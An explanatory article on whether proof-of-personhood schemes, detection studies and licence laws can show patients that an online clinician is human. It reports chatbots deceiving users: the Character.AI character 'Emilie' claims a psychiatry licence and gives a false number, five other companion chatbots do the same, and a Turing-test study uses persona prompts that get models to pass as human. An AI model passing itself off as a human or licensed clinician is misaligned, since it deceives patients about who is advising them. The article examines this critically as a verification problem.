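# Can Proof of Personhood Show That an Online Clinician Is Human?

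## What a patient needs to verify and what these protocols were built for

Proof of personhood schemes aim to give each human being one account or credential, and machines none. Computer scientists devised them for online votes, cryptocurrencies and giveaways, where someone with many accounts can gain an unfair advantage over people who have one. Telemedicine has a problem that sounds similar. A patient who consults a clinician by text or video sees no clinic, receptionist or diploma on the wall, and AI systems can now converse fluently about symptoms, so the patient may reasonably wonder whether the clinician is human.

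Suppose a patient with a sore red eye opens a health chat. An AI assistant asks some questions, explains what the symptoms might mean and offers to connect the patient with a provider. A new name appears, and the replies are quick, polite and, as far as the patient can judge, sensible. After ten minutes the provider suggests a video call, and a woman in a white coat asks the patient to move the eye closer to the camera. The patient doesn't know at what point the software stopped answering.

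Commercial products already include handovers of this kind. In March 2026 Amazon began opening its Health AI assistant to customers of its website and app. The assistant passes patients to providers at One Medical, Amazon's primary care business, by message, by video or in person. Amazon does not intend the assistant for diagnosis or treatment without a care provider's support, so it matters clinically that a human takes over. Patients have to rely on Amazon's assurance that this happens.

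Seeing a clinician's face on video is weaker evidence than it used to be that the clinician is human. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) noted that convincing deepfake calls had already imitated company executives and politicians, and expected that people on a video chat might soon be unable to tell a real person from a disguised or wholly simulated one. In August 2026, Palepu (2026) reported that AMIE, Google's research medical AI, had held real-time video consultations in a randomized study with simulated cases, reading visual and auditory cues and guiding virtual physical examinations. Although the study concerned clinical skill rather than disguise, it shows that an examination over video no longer implies a human examiner.

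### Six claims inside one question

The question "Is this a human clinician?" combines at least six claims, and any of them can be true while another is false. In the table, an issuer is the body that checks people and gives out credentials.

| Claim | What it asserts | How it can hold while another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity at enrolment | A human being stood before the issuer when it gave out the credential | A real person enrols twice with two sets of papers, so uniqueness fails |
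| Uniqueness | The holder has no second credential from the same issuer | Someone with exactly one credential lends it to a cousin, so holder binding fails |
| Holder binding | The person using the credential is the person who received it | A doctor signs in with her own fingerprint and leaves the room while the session runs, so presence fails |
| Presence | This person is live in the conversation now | An attentive human being is on camera but has no right to practise, so licence fails |
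| Licence | This person holds a valid licence to practise | A licensed doctor sends replies that an AI system wrote, so authorship fails |
| Authorship | The words and the clinical judgement come from this person and not from an AI system | An untrained impostor does all her own talking, so licence fails again |

*Fake Therapist Fooled Hundreds Online Until She Died, State Records Say*, a July 2024 KFF Health News story based on records from Florida and Tennessee, describes a real case of the impostor in the last row. Peggy Randolph, a social worker licensed in both states, worked for the online therapy company Brightside Health from January 2021 to February 2023. According to the records, Randolph's wife, who had no licence and no training in counselling, conducted the online sessions in her place. Brightside's internal investigation found that the wife had been seeing all of Randolph's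 patients "for a long time". Randolph denied knowing that her wife was using her login, though she received the pay for the sessions. The deception was discovered only after the wife died, when a patient realised they had been talking to the wrong person.

Of the six claims, holder binding is the one that failed in this case. A human being had enrolled, the licence was genuine, and nothing in the story suggests a second account. The woman in the sessions was live and did her own talking. But the licence belonged to someone else, so the other claims lost their value. The claims help a patient only when they are true of the same person at the same time. A check for a live human being alone would presumably have passed Randolph's wife at every session.

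Authorship is harder to establish than the rest because it comes in degrees. A physician may write a reply unaided, correct a draft that software produced, or send the draft unread. Shah (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, argues that the safest way to advance real-time diagnostic AI is a three-way consultation in which the system supports doctor and patient together. A patient in such a consultation knows that some of the judgement comes from software. The troubling case is when the face, fingerprint and licence are all the doctor's but the judgement secretly comes from software.

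### The Sybil attack

Proof of personhood began with a different worry, about computer networks. Peer-to-peer networks, in which many machines share work without a central server, store a file in several places or have several machines do the same task so that one dishonest participant cannot spoil the result. But a computer on such a network can identify the others only by the identities they present, and one participant can present many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named this attack and asked how a computer could establish that two identities belong to different parties.

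To check an identity, a system can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted. Douceur examined the last two methods in the absence of a trusted agency.

A test must demand something that one party could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a computational puzzle before a deadline. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network must admit can pass as ρ participants, so someone with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest laptop can pass as a thousand people. The tests must also reach everybody at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another, each under a new name, without limit.

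Vouching does not keep fake identities out of the network. If the network admits any newcomer for whom q existing members vouch, attackers who control q accepted identities can vouch for as many fake ones as they please. Even a lone attacker with minimal resources can gain multiple identities if the honest members test newcomers at different times, because the attacker can present a different identity to each separate group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, the attacker can get a hundred identities accepted.

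Without a trusted authority, false identities remain possible unless participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests every identity simultaneously across the whole system, and each identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are cheats in the system. Douceur judged that no large network could meet those conditions in practice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the one approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur gave no method for making sure each party gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to do that by hand or in person, and somebody has to find and revoke lost or stolen certificates.

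### Votes, coins and one body each

Cryptocurrencies turned this into a live political question. Bitcoin admits anyone and keeps no membership list, so it weights participants by the computing work they can prove they have done (proof of work). Other currencies weight them by the coins they hold (proof of stake). Both methods give richer participants more say. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017) to give each physical person equal weight instead.

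Borge and colleagues proposed giving out tokens at a party. Attendees enter a hall before a fixed time, after which nobody else can come in. Each organiser records a fresh cryptographic key from each attendee and stamps the attendee with ink, and the attendee then moves to a second room with no way back. Everyone leaves with exactly one token. Nobody shows a document, and guests may cover their faces. The tokens were meant to run a currency, PoPCoin, in which every holder has the same chance of minting new coins, a kind of basic income. EPFL DEDIS, the laboratory behind the project at the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, lists a first test party in November 2017 and a fourteenth a year later.

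*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) widens the proposed uses of proof of personhood to include online voting, juries drawn by lot, a replacement for the puzzles that websites use against bots, and "like" and follower counts that include each real person once. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews the projects that existed by then and finds that all but one paid, or planned to pay, their members a basic income in cryptocurrency. These payments encourage people to join, but also to join more than once.

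Most schemes that matter for a patient belong to three families. Biometric schemes measure the body, for instance by scanning the iris, then compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled and turn away anyone who matches. Aadhaar, India's identity programme, covers more than a billion people. Ford calculates that an iris matcher that wrongly reports a match in one of every 100,000 comparisons would match a newcomer to about 10,000 strangers, so Aadhaar has to combine two irises with ten fingerprints.

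Social-graph schemes use an account's ties to other accounts as evidence that it belongs to a distinct person. These ties usually come from members vouching for people they know. The schemes can work without scanners or government documents, but they have the weakness that Douceur found in vouching and need some way to limit it.

Credential-based schemes start from an identity check that an institution has already made, such as for a passport or tax number. An issuer uses that check to create a personhood credential, which shows that the holder is a person without revealing who they are. This usually relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing anything else. The newest such design, from *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), builds on the digital identity wallets that European Union states must provide by December 2026. An issuer checks the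 wallet once per period and provides a limited number of anonymous tokens, and the holder's browser uses one at each website that requires it. These schemes can overlap with biometric and social ones, since an issuer may itself rely on biometrics or social ties.

### Counting people and checking one counterpart

Designers judge a scheme by how well it works across a whole population, whatever it uses as its root. If one account in a million belongs to an impostor, a vote is still sound, a follower count is still accurate and a basic income fund loses only a millionth of its money, so the scheme's Sybil resistance would be excellent. But the patient in the video call is dealing with only one other party, and if that party is the impostor, the check has failed completely for that patient.

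The designers openly aim to limit how many identities one person can present. Porcelli guarantees that, within one period, a single person can appear to a site as at most k₁ + k₂ + … visitors, the total number of tokens that the site's accepted issuers grant each person. This holds only if the issuers are honest and each person enrols under one pseudonym, and today's wallets do not enforce the second condition. People can still sell their tokens, but the guarantee limits how many they can sell, and in the ideal version the limit is one. Adler and colleagues reason the same way about a dating site. Someone may hand a single verified account to an AI system and set it to deceive people, but will do less damage with one profile than with a hundred. A single such account is still enough to deceive a patient.

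If one clinician in a million is an impostor, a patient's risk is also one in a million, lower than that of most medical care, but only if patients draw clinicians at random and each impostor sees few patients. Fraudsters choose whom to approach. The Brightside case involved a single login, and the federal database of health data breaches puts the number of people whose information the unauthorised user accessed at 767. An AI system behind one verified account could presumably hold far more conversations than Randolph's wife did. This suggests that a cap on accounts does little to limit harm when one account can treat hundreds of people, though that is an inference, since Porcelli and Adler and colleagues worked out their limits for websites and social platforms, not clinics.

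The technical work on these protocols has also focused on a different problem from the patient's. Ford separates biometric authentication, in which a phone compares one face with one stored template, from the search through everyone enrolled that is needed to establish uniqueness. The patient needs something much closer to the phone's comparison, a check that the person on the screen matches the one doctor whose name is on the account. That check is easier and doesn't need a database of a billion irises. But it has to happen during the consultation, and *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026), which proposes repeated timed tests of human presence, classes existing proof-of-personhood systems as one-time checks.

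Medicine also doesn't share the constraint these protocols were built around, which is the lack of a trusted authority. Douceur's result applies to networks that have no such authority, and cryptocurrency projects avoid one on principle. Doctors and therapists already answer to licensing bodies. The hard part for telehealth is linking a licensing body's records to the face and words on the patient's screen.

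Porcelli requires the design to let people have a program act for them within their own quota, and accepts that a site cannot tell the program from the person. A reader loses nothing by sending software to fetch web pages, but a patient whose doctor has software write the replies loses the assurance the check was meant to give, that a human wrote them.

A patient usually also wants a named clinician, whose record other people can look up and whom a board can discipline. Ford deliberately leaves out names, along with nationality, education and certificates, because none of them should affect a person's vote. Adler and colleagues require that a holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service, with no way for the services to link the pseudonyms, and they state that a personhood credential by default cannot validate anyone's legal identity. These rules protect dissidents and anonymous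 posters. When Brightside learned what had happened, it was able to report Randolph to the state licensing authorities because the account carried her legal name, and she surrendered both licences.

A clinician could prove both personhood and licensure. Adler and colleagues note that holders might combine a personhood credential with others, such as an attestation of where they went to college, and a medical licence could be added in the same way. Cryptography would even let doctors prove they hold a licence without revealing their names. The patient would then know that a licensed physician was behind the account, but not whom to name in a complaint.

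## Experiments on telling a clinician from an AI

Credentials and iris scans would be unnecessary if patients could recognize an AI from the conversation itself. Researchers have tested this with written replies, live chats, voices and faces, and judges' accuracy ranges from chance to near-perfect. Much of this variation comes from the set-up, especially whether the judges know to look for an AI and how hard anyone has tried to make it sound human.

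### Single replies

In an early test, reported in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) had ChatGPT answer ten questions that patients had sent to a health care provider, at about the same length as the provider's own replies. They showed ten replies to each of 392 American adults, told them that five came from the chatbot, and paid a bonus for correct answers. Participants correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's replies and 65.1% of the provider's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had corrected the provider's typos and cut the chatbot's advice to consult a provider, so participants lacked two clues that a patient might have had.

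Two years later the margin over guessing was smaller. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, asked 13 experts, most of them psychologists, to respond to 18 short scenes from couples therapy and told them they were competing with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. Colleagues picked the best reply from each side for each scene. A panel of 830 American adults then recognised the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time. They recognised the therapist's reply to one scene 78% of the time but to another only 33% of the time, so their idea of how a therapist writes sometimes made them less accurate than guessing.

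The panel also rated each reply out of 35 for qualities such as empathy. ChatGPT's replies averaged 30 when readers thought a therapist had written them, while therapists' replies averaged 23 when readers thought ChatGPT had written them. Readers rated each reply before guessing who wrote it, so they may have reasoned that a reply they liked must have come from a person. A patient who reasoned the same way would be more confident that an AI was a human clinician the more sympathetic its replies were.

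Some medical texts are much easier to tell apart. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines, three evaluators recognised between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers. But the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', and someone hiding an AI could tell it to write less. Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* were right 83.1% of the time. They recognised 154 of 160 human answers but mistook 48 of 160 AI answers for human ones, which is the error that would deceive a patient.

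Medical training doesn't seem to help much in telling human text from AI text. In *Confidence without consensus?* (October 2026), eight urologists read abstracts of 15 urology studies, each in the original human version and in versions by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They recognised 62.4% of the human abstracts and 49.3% of the AI ones, including only 40% of Claude's. A chat might offer more clues than a research abstract, which is formal and leaves little room for personality, but patients would be judging it with less knowledge of urology.

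### Readers with no reason to suspect an AI

The judges in these two surveys of the public knew that some of the replies came from software, a warning that patients don't get in an ordinary consultation. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, came closer to ordinary conditions. They recruited 243 medical professionals and 276 relatives of children with asthma in Shanghai, and gave each person five answers to common questions about the disease. Some received answers from a published expert guide and others from GPT-4o. Only the last item on the questionnaire asked who had written the answers.

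Of the people who read the experts' text, 80.6% said a human had written it, while 7.3% of those who read GPT-4o's text recognised it as AI. Someone who called every text human would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so the high figure for human text mostly reflects trust and is little evidence of skill. The relatives were real caregivers, not members of a paid panel, which makes the result more relevant to patients, although they read general advice rather than replies to their own questions. A lung specialist had removed the worst of the AI answers beforehand.

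Live chat gives people more to judge from, but they may not use it. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial in which 92 American women texted with a program about heart attack symptoms. The program introduced itself as HeartBot but did not say it was an AI system. When the researchers later asked, 34% of the women thought they had texted with a human. Women who had used chatbots before were no better at recognising one.

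HeartBot was simple by current standards. It sent messages that researchers had written, in conversations that averaged 13 minutes. If it deceived 34% of its users despite the script and its name, a modern language model with a doctor's name would presumably deceive more, though nobody tested that. The 34% is a rough figure because the women answered four to six weeks after the chat. The study also had no comparison group who texted with a nurse, so we can't know how many women would have mistaken a nurse for a bot.

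### Questioning the other party

In a live chat, a suspicious patient can ask anything, whereas a CAPTCHA sets a fixed kind of puzzle. Alan Turing proposed a test based on this kind of open questioning in 1950, and Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it with current systems in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and an AI simultaneously on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The researchers recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games.

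Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. They mistook ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in only 23% of games, so most of them were paying attention.

These results depended on a persona prompt, an instruction that gives the model a character to play. Every model was instructed that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also instructed it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that addition, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Adding the persona reduced the share of games in which interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 from 64% to 27%.

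The interrogators' reasons help explain the change. They most often cited language style and the flow of the conversation, and their verdicts were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something. A casual, slangy character with gaps in their knowledge goes against what people expect of an AI. People expect a doctor to be knowledgeable, careful and polite, which is how chatbots tend to write. An AI may therefore need less disguise to pass as a doctor than as a teenager, but Jones and Bergen did not test a clinical persona. Hatch and colleagues told ChatGPT to behave as a couples therapist, but did not compare it with a version without that instruction.

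Five minutes is short for a consultation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people and a limit of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators identified the human in 41% of the games, which is no better than guessing and possibly worse. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference.

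Questions about daily life, the weather or human experiences did little to expose the AI. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Few patients seem likely to type gibberish to someone who may be their doctor. Unlike the interrogators, patients also wouldn't know that exactly one of two parties was an AI, or have a real person alongside for comparison. In UC San Diego's press release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advised that people who meet strangers online should be "much less confident" that they are talking to a human.

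The texts may no longer contain any trace of their origin, or people may miss the traces that are there. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using more than 3,800 human judges. Each judge read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then saw one human and one AI answer to a question about it. The researchers measured sensitivity with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as judges tell the two sources apart better.

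People scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5 when asked to pick the AI's answer. When asked to pick the human's answer, which is closer to what a patient wants to do, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typos and length still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge.

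### Voices and faces

AI has had more trouble passing as human in speech. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues built an online game in which 397 players listened to recorded dialogues, typically under a minute long, and decided whether one of the speakers was human. Players judged the nine AI voice systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. What the systems said was close to human level, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

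Players who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, so experience may help more with voices than with text. The systems in the game, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer of these faults. The game also didn't test whether players could detect a clone of a familiar voice, as a patient would have to do when hearing what seems to be their regular doctor.

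The most relevant video experiment put people in live calls with AI avatars. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recruited 200 adults without telling them they would be talking to an AI, and instructed the avatars to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5% of participants reported that they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% reported that they never had. The cues they mentioned most often were unnatural movement, followed by tone of voice. The avatars also took an average of 3.8 seconds to respond, while people talking face to face leave gaps of about a quarter of a second.

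This is the best evidence that patients could recognise an AI without help, but it probably overstates how well people do. The researchers asked participants how long they had taken to realise they were talking to an AI, which revealed the answer and invited hindsight bias. Every call was also with an avatar, so nobody could mistake a real person on a poor connection for an avatar. Barrington and colleagues expect realism to improve quickly and describe their data as a benchmark for its time.

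Most research on faces uses recordings instead of live calls. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of still images and concludes that untrained people mostly perform near chance on high-quality fake faces. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a survey of research on images, sound and video, likewise reports that accuracy can stay close to chance but varies greatly from one video to another.

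People tend to do somewhat better with video and sound. The 110 participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) judged 63.3% of clips correctly, and 68.0% after they had seen the right answers and tried again. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people caught 72% of deepfakes and were as confident when judging fakes as when judging real videos. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted 26.7% of manipulated clips as authentic. For *Avatar V* (2026), the developers of an avatar generator showed annotators a real recording next to its synthetic copy. The annotators picked the real one 77.8% of the time, but a patient has no real recording to use for comparison.

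*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports a far better score for human viewers, but it measures the judgement of a crowd rather than of one person, such as a patient alone in a consultation. The researchers averaged many viewers' ratings of each video before calculating the score, which was 93.1 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The automated detectors scored lower.

Deepfake studies also mix two kinds of deception that cause different failures. With a fully synthetic avatar, no human is on the call, so the claim of presence fails. A face swap can put a doctor's face on another person, in which case a human is present but holder binding fails. Even an unaltered face doesn't establish authorship, since a therapist can appear on camera and secretly take every reply from ChatGPT.

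### What a verdict of "human" is worth

How far patients can trust their own judgement depends both on detection rates and on what share of the clinicians they meet are AIs. If *s* is that share, *h* is the rate at which people correctly call a human human, and *m* is the rate at which they mistake an AI for a human, then the chance that a verdict of "human" is right is (1 − *s*)*h* / ((1 − *s*)*h* + *sm*).

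Judges in a study by Nov and colleagues called 65.1% of the provider's replies human, and also 34.5% of the chatbot's. Suppose, as an example and not an estimate from any study, that one in ten online clinicians is secretly an AI. At those rates, patients in 1,000 consultations would meet 900 humans and correctly call 586 of them human. They would also meet 100 AIs and wrongly call about 35 of them human. So 94% of the 621 "human" verdicts would be right.

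That is a small gain, because a patient who assumed that everyone was human would already be right 90% of the time. With the rates from Hatch and colleagues, a verdict of "human" would be right 91% of the time. With the rates from Nov and colleagues, patients would also wrongly accuse 314 human clinicians of being AIs while correctly identifying 65 AIs. If half of all online clinicians were AIs, a verdict of "human" would be right only 65% of the time.

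Real patients might do worse than this, since the judges in both studies knew they were looking for an AI. People who expect a human, like the families in Shanghai, call nearly everything human, so their judgment is little evidence that a clinician is one. Patients in a text chat therefore cannot rely on their own impression to tell who is writing. A live video call is better evidence for now, because avatars still move oddly and pause too long.

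### Automated detectors

Software can find traces of AI writing that people miss. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose AI models a text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but the result does little to favor the product, since a general-purpose model did about as well. A patient could paste a clinician's messages into such a model and ask who wrote them.

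However, Desai and colleagues tested documents that averaged 751 words and included essays, news and fiction, but no medical chats. The physicians who answered questions about medicines wrote a median of 77 words, so a patient would need to collect many messages to reach a comparable length.

Detectors have done worse on live conversation. Barrington and colleagues ran several detectors on their calls and reported their equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate when it is set to miss AIs at the same rate as it wrongly flags humans. The best text detector had an equal error rate of 8% with one supplier's avatars and 23% with the other's, and two other text detectors did no better than guessing. The lowest rate was 23% for audio detectors and 33% for video detectors. A telehealth platform that used the best video detector at that setting would wrongly flag about a third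 of its human clinicians.

Mixed authorship is hard to classify even in long documents. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in Desai and colleagues' comparison, detected the AI's involvement 81% of the time. Some of those edits had changed only a few words, so a doctor who used software to tidy the grammar could be hard to distinguish from one who had it write the whole reply.

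In the reverse case, a doctor takes advice from an AI and puts it into her own words. Desai and colleagues had a small set of similar texts, in which people had retold a model's stories. Fable 5.2 traced the ideas to an AI in 98% of them, but Gemini 4 Argon, which was nearly as good at judging prose, did so in only 30%.

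## Pennsylvania's lawsuit over a chatbot that claimed a medical licence

A suspicious patient can ask an online clinician for a licence number, which is simpler than studying the clinician's prose or pauses. In spring 2026, an investigator for the state of Pennsylvania asked a chatbot for its licence number and received a false one. The state then sued the company that runs the chatbot. Its case relies on holding the operator of an AI system responsible when the system poses as a clinician, a remedy that needs no cryptography.

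### The conversation with "Emilie"

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to invented characters. Users write a character's description, and a large language model generates the character's replies. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, the service has more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. The basic version is free.

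William King, who investigates professional misconduct for the department, opened a free account from Harrisburg with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he picked one called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times, though that figure doesn't show how many people were involved.

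King wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed that it had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was fully registered as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which registers doctors in the United Kingdom.

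King then asked about Pennsylvania. The chatbot said it was licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

There was no clinician behind "Emilie", so all six claims were false. Asking the chatbot directly did not reveal this, because it answered in character. A language model playing a psychiatrist tends to produce what a psychiatrist would plausibly write next, and a psychiatrist asked for a licence number can give one.

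### The state's claim and the company's defence

The state filed its petition on 1 May 2026 in the Commonwealth Court, which has statewide jurisdiction. The petition makes one claim, under the state's Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone except a medical doctor to practise medicine, to "purport" to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so, for instance by calling themselves a physician. The state argues that the chatbot's use of the title of psychiatrist and its false licence number each violated the ban on such claims.

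This makes the case easier to prove than a malpractice or fraud claim. The Act lets the medical board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured, so the state doesn't have to find a patient who believed "Emilie" and came to harm. An investigator who knew he was talking to software could supply the evidence.

The petition asks the court to order Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, to stop practising medicine unlawfully. It does not seek money. In its announcement of the suit, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would bind the company while the case continued. In Levy's (2026) summary for the Associated Press, the state alleges that the chatbots deceive users into thinking a licensed professional is advising them.

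The company would not discuss the litigation, but Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* includes its general reply. The company said the characters are fictional, made by users and meant for entertainment and role-play. It also said that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should not rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert describes the legal argument based on such disclaimers, which is that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

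This argument has some merit, since an actor who plays a surgeon on television also claims a qualification she doesn't have, and no medical board pursues her. But viewers can't describe their symptoms to the actor and get her opinion. The argument about reliance also fits the statute poorly, because the state's claim depends on what the character held itself out to be, not on whether anyone was deceived.

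The company may do better arguing that users create the characters. The petition accuses it of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor, and the Act was plainly written with human impostors in mind. A court would have to decide who is holding forth as a doctor when a user writes a one-line description, the company's model composes the replies and the character is not a person. But the user who created "Emilie" presumably didn't write the licence number, so the company's model is the most likely source of the most damaging sentence in the case.

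It is also unclear how well a disclaimer protects a user when the character contradicts it. A user might read at the edge of the screen that "Emilie" isn't real, then read in the chat that she is licensed in Pennsylvania. King was never in doubt, so we can't tell from his conversation which statement a distressed user would believe.

### A bankruptcy before a judgment

While the case was pending, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 in order to sell itself under court supervision. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer was found.

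Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes it as a call for protections in any sale. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states had found possible violations that included chatbots posing as licensed professionals. They had tried to negotiate terms with the company before it went bankrupt but reached no agreement. They now want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys, and to end misleading claims about whether characters are human.

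The notice describes Pennsylvania's case as an allegation, and neither Bot Mutiny's report nor the company's announcements mention a ruling on the injunction. Bankruptcy suspends most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments enforcing health and safety rules, so the bankruptcy filing did not by itself stop Pennsylvania's case.

"Emilie" or characters like it may remain available after Character.ai's bankruptcy, because the winning bidder for the platform intends to keep the service running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, names that bidder as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid a little over $32 million for the platform, its brand and its AI models. An affiliate of Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court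 has set a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

The chat histories go with it. The company says that this is not a sale to a data buyer, that users will keep access to their own conversations and that under-18s' accounts will not be transferred. Bot Mutiny reports the states' earlier view that the chats include mental-health disclosures, and that some reveal so much about a person's job, home and location that no one could make them anonymous. A real psychiatrist would owe a patient confidentiality, and a user who believed "Emilie" was licensed might well have expected the same from the character.

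### Ten chatbots, five false licence numbers

"Emilie" was one character on one site, chosen by an investigator who was looking for problems. A month after the suit, the news organisation Spotlight PA ran a similar test elsewhere, described in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026). Its staff used online articles and message boards to find ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. On each, a reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or, where there was none, typed in a description to create one. The reporter then gave the chatbot made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

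On five of the sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI), characters claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when prompted.

Five out of ten is not a reliable estimate of how common the behaviour is, because the sites were picked for popularity and one conversation on a site is a poor guide to the next. In some of the tests, the reporter had also asked for a doctor, and people who create their own doctor character are unlikely to be fooled by it. King's case was more troubling in this respect, because somebody else had written "Emilie" and he found the character through an ordinary search.

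The test does show that Character.AI was not the only product to give a false licence number. Products from several other companies also gave one when a user asked about a licence, while Pennsylvania's suit against their competitor was in the news. An order against Character Technologies would not apply to any of the five.

### What a licence lookup would have caught

Anyone can search Pennsylvania's licence records online for free. A patient who looked for PS306189 among the state's doctors would have found nobody, which would have exposed "Emilie" within minutes. The same check would have worked against the five chatbots that Spotlight PA caught. The General Medical Council also publishes its register, but a first name alone gives a patient little to search for.

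The patient has to compare the name as well as the number, because a matching number alone is weak evidence. Six digits allow a million combinations, so if a state had issued 100,000 licences in that format, for example, one invented number in ten would belong to a real doctor by chance.

A lookup also depends on the patient thinking of it, knowing which state's records to search and being well enough to do it. Someone who has just told a stranger that they feel empty and tired all the time may not feel up to checking that stranger's licence.

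The lookup's more serious weakness is that it catches only impostors who invent their details. Anyone can copy a real doctor's name and licence number from the public records that patients use to check them. A chatbot that quoted a real psychiatrist's details would pass, as would the impostor in the Brightside case, who worked under a genuine licence. The lookup supports the claim of licence by showing that a licence exists and is in good standing, but it provides no holder binding, because nothing in a public record connects it to the party in the chat. A licence tied to a cryptographic key would be harder for an impostor to use, which matters more now that deepfakes of real doctors are circulating.

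A patient can narrow the gap by finding the doctor's practice independently, phoning it and asking whether the doctor is treating them online. This works for a psychiatrist with a receptionist, but less well on a telehealth platform, where the only number to call may belong to the company whose claim the patient is trying to check.

### Laws that make the operator responsible

Several legislatures have decided not to rely on patients to do the checking. California already prohibited people from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence. AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, makes that prohibition enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or operation. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing care or advice when an AI system is doing so. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.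 The board that licenses each profession enforces the law, so the Medical Board of California would handle a case about a chatbot posing as a physician.

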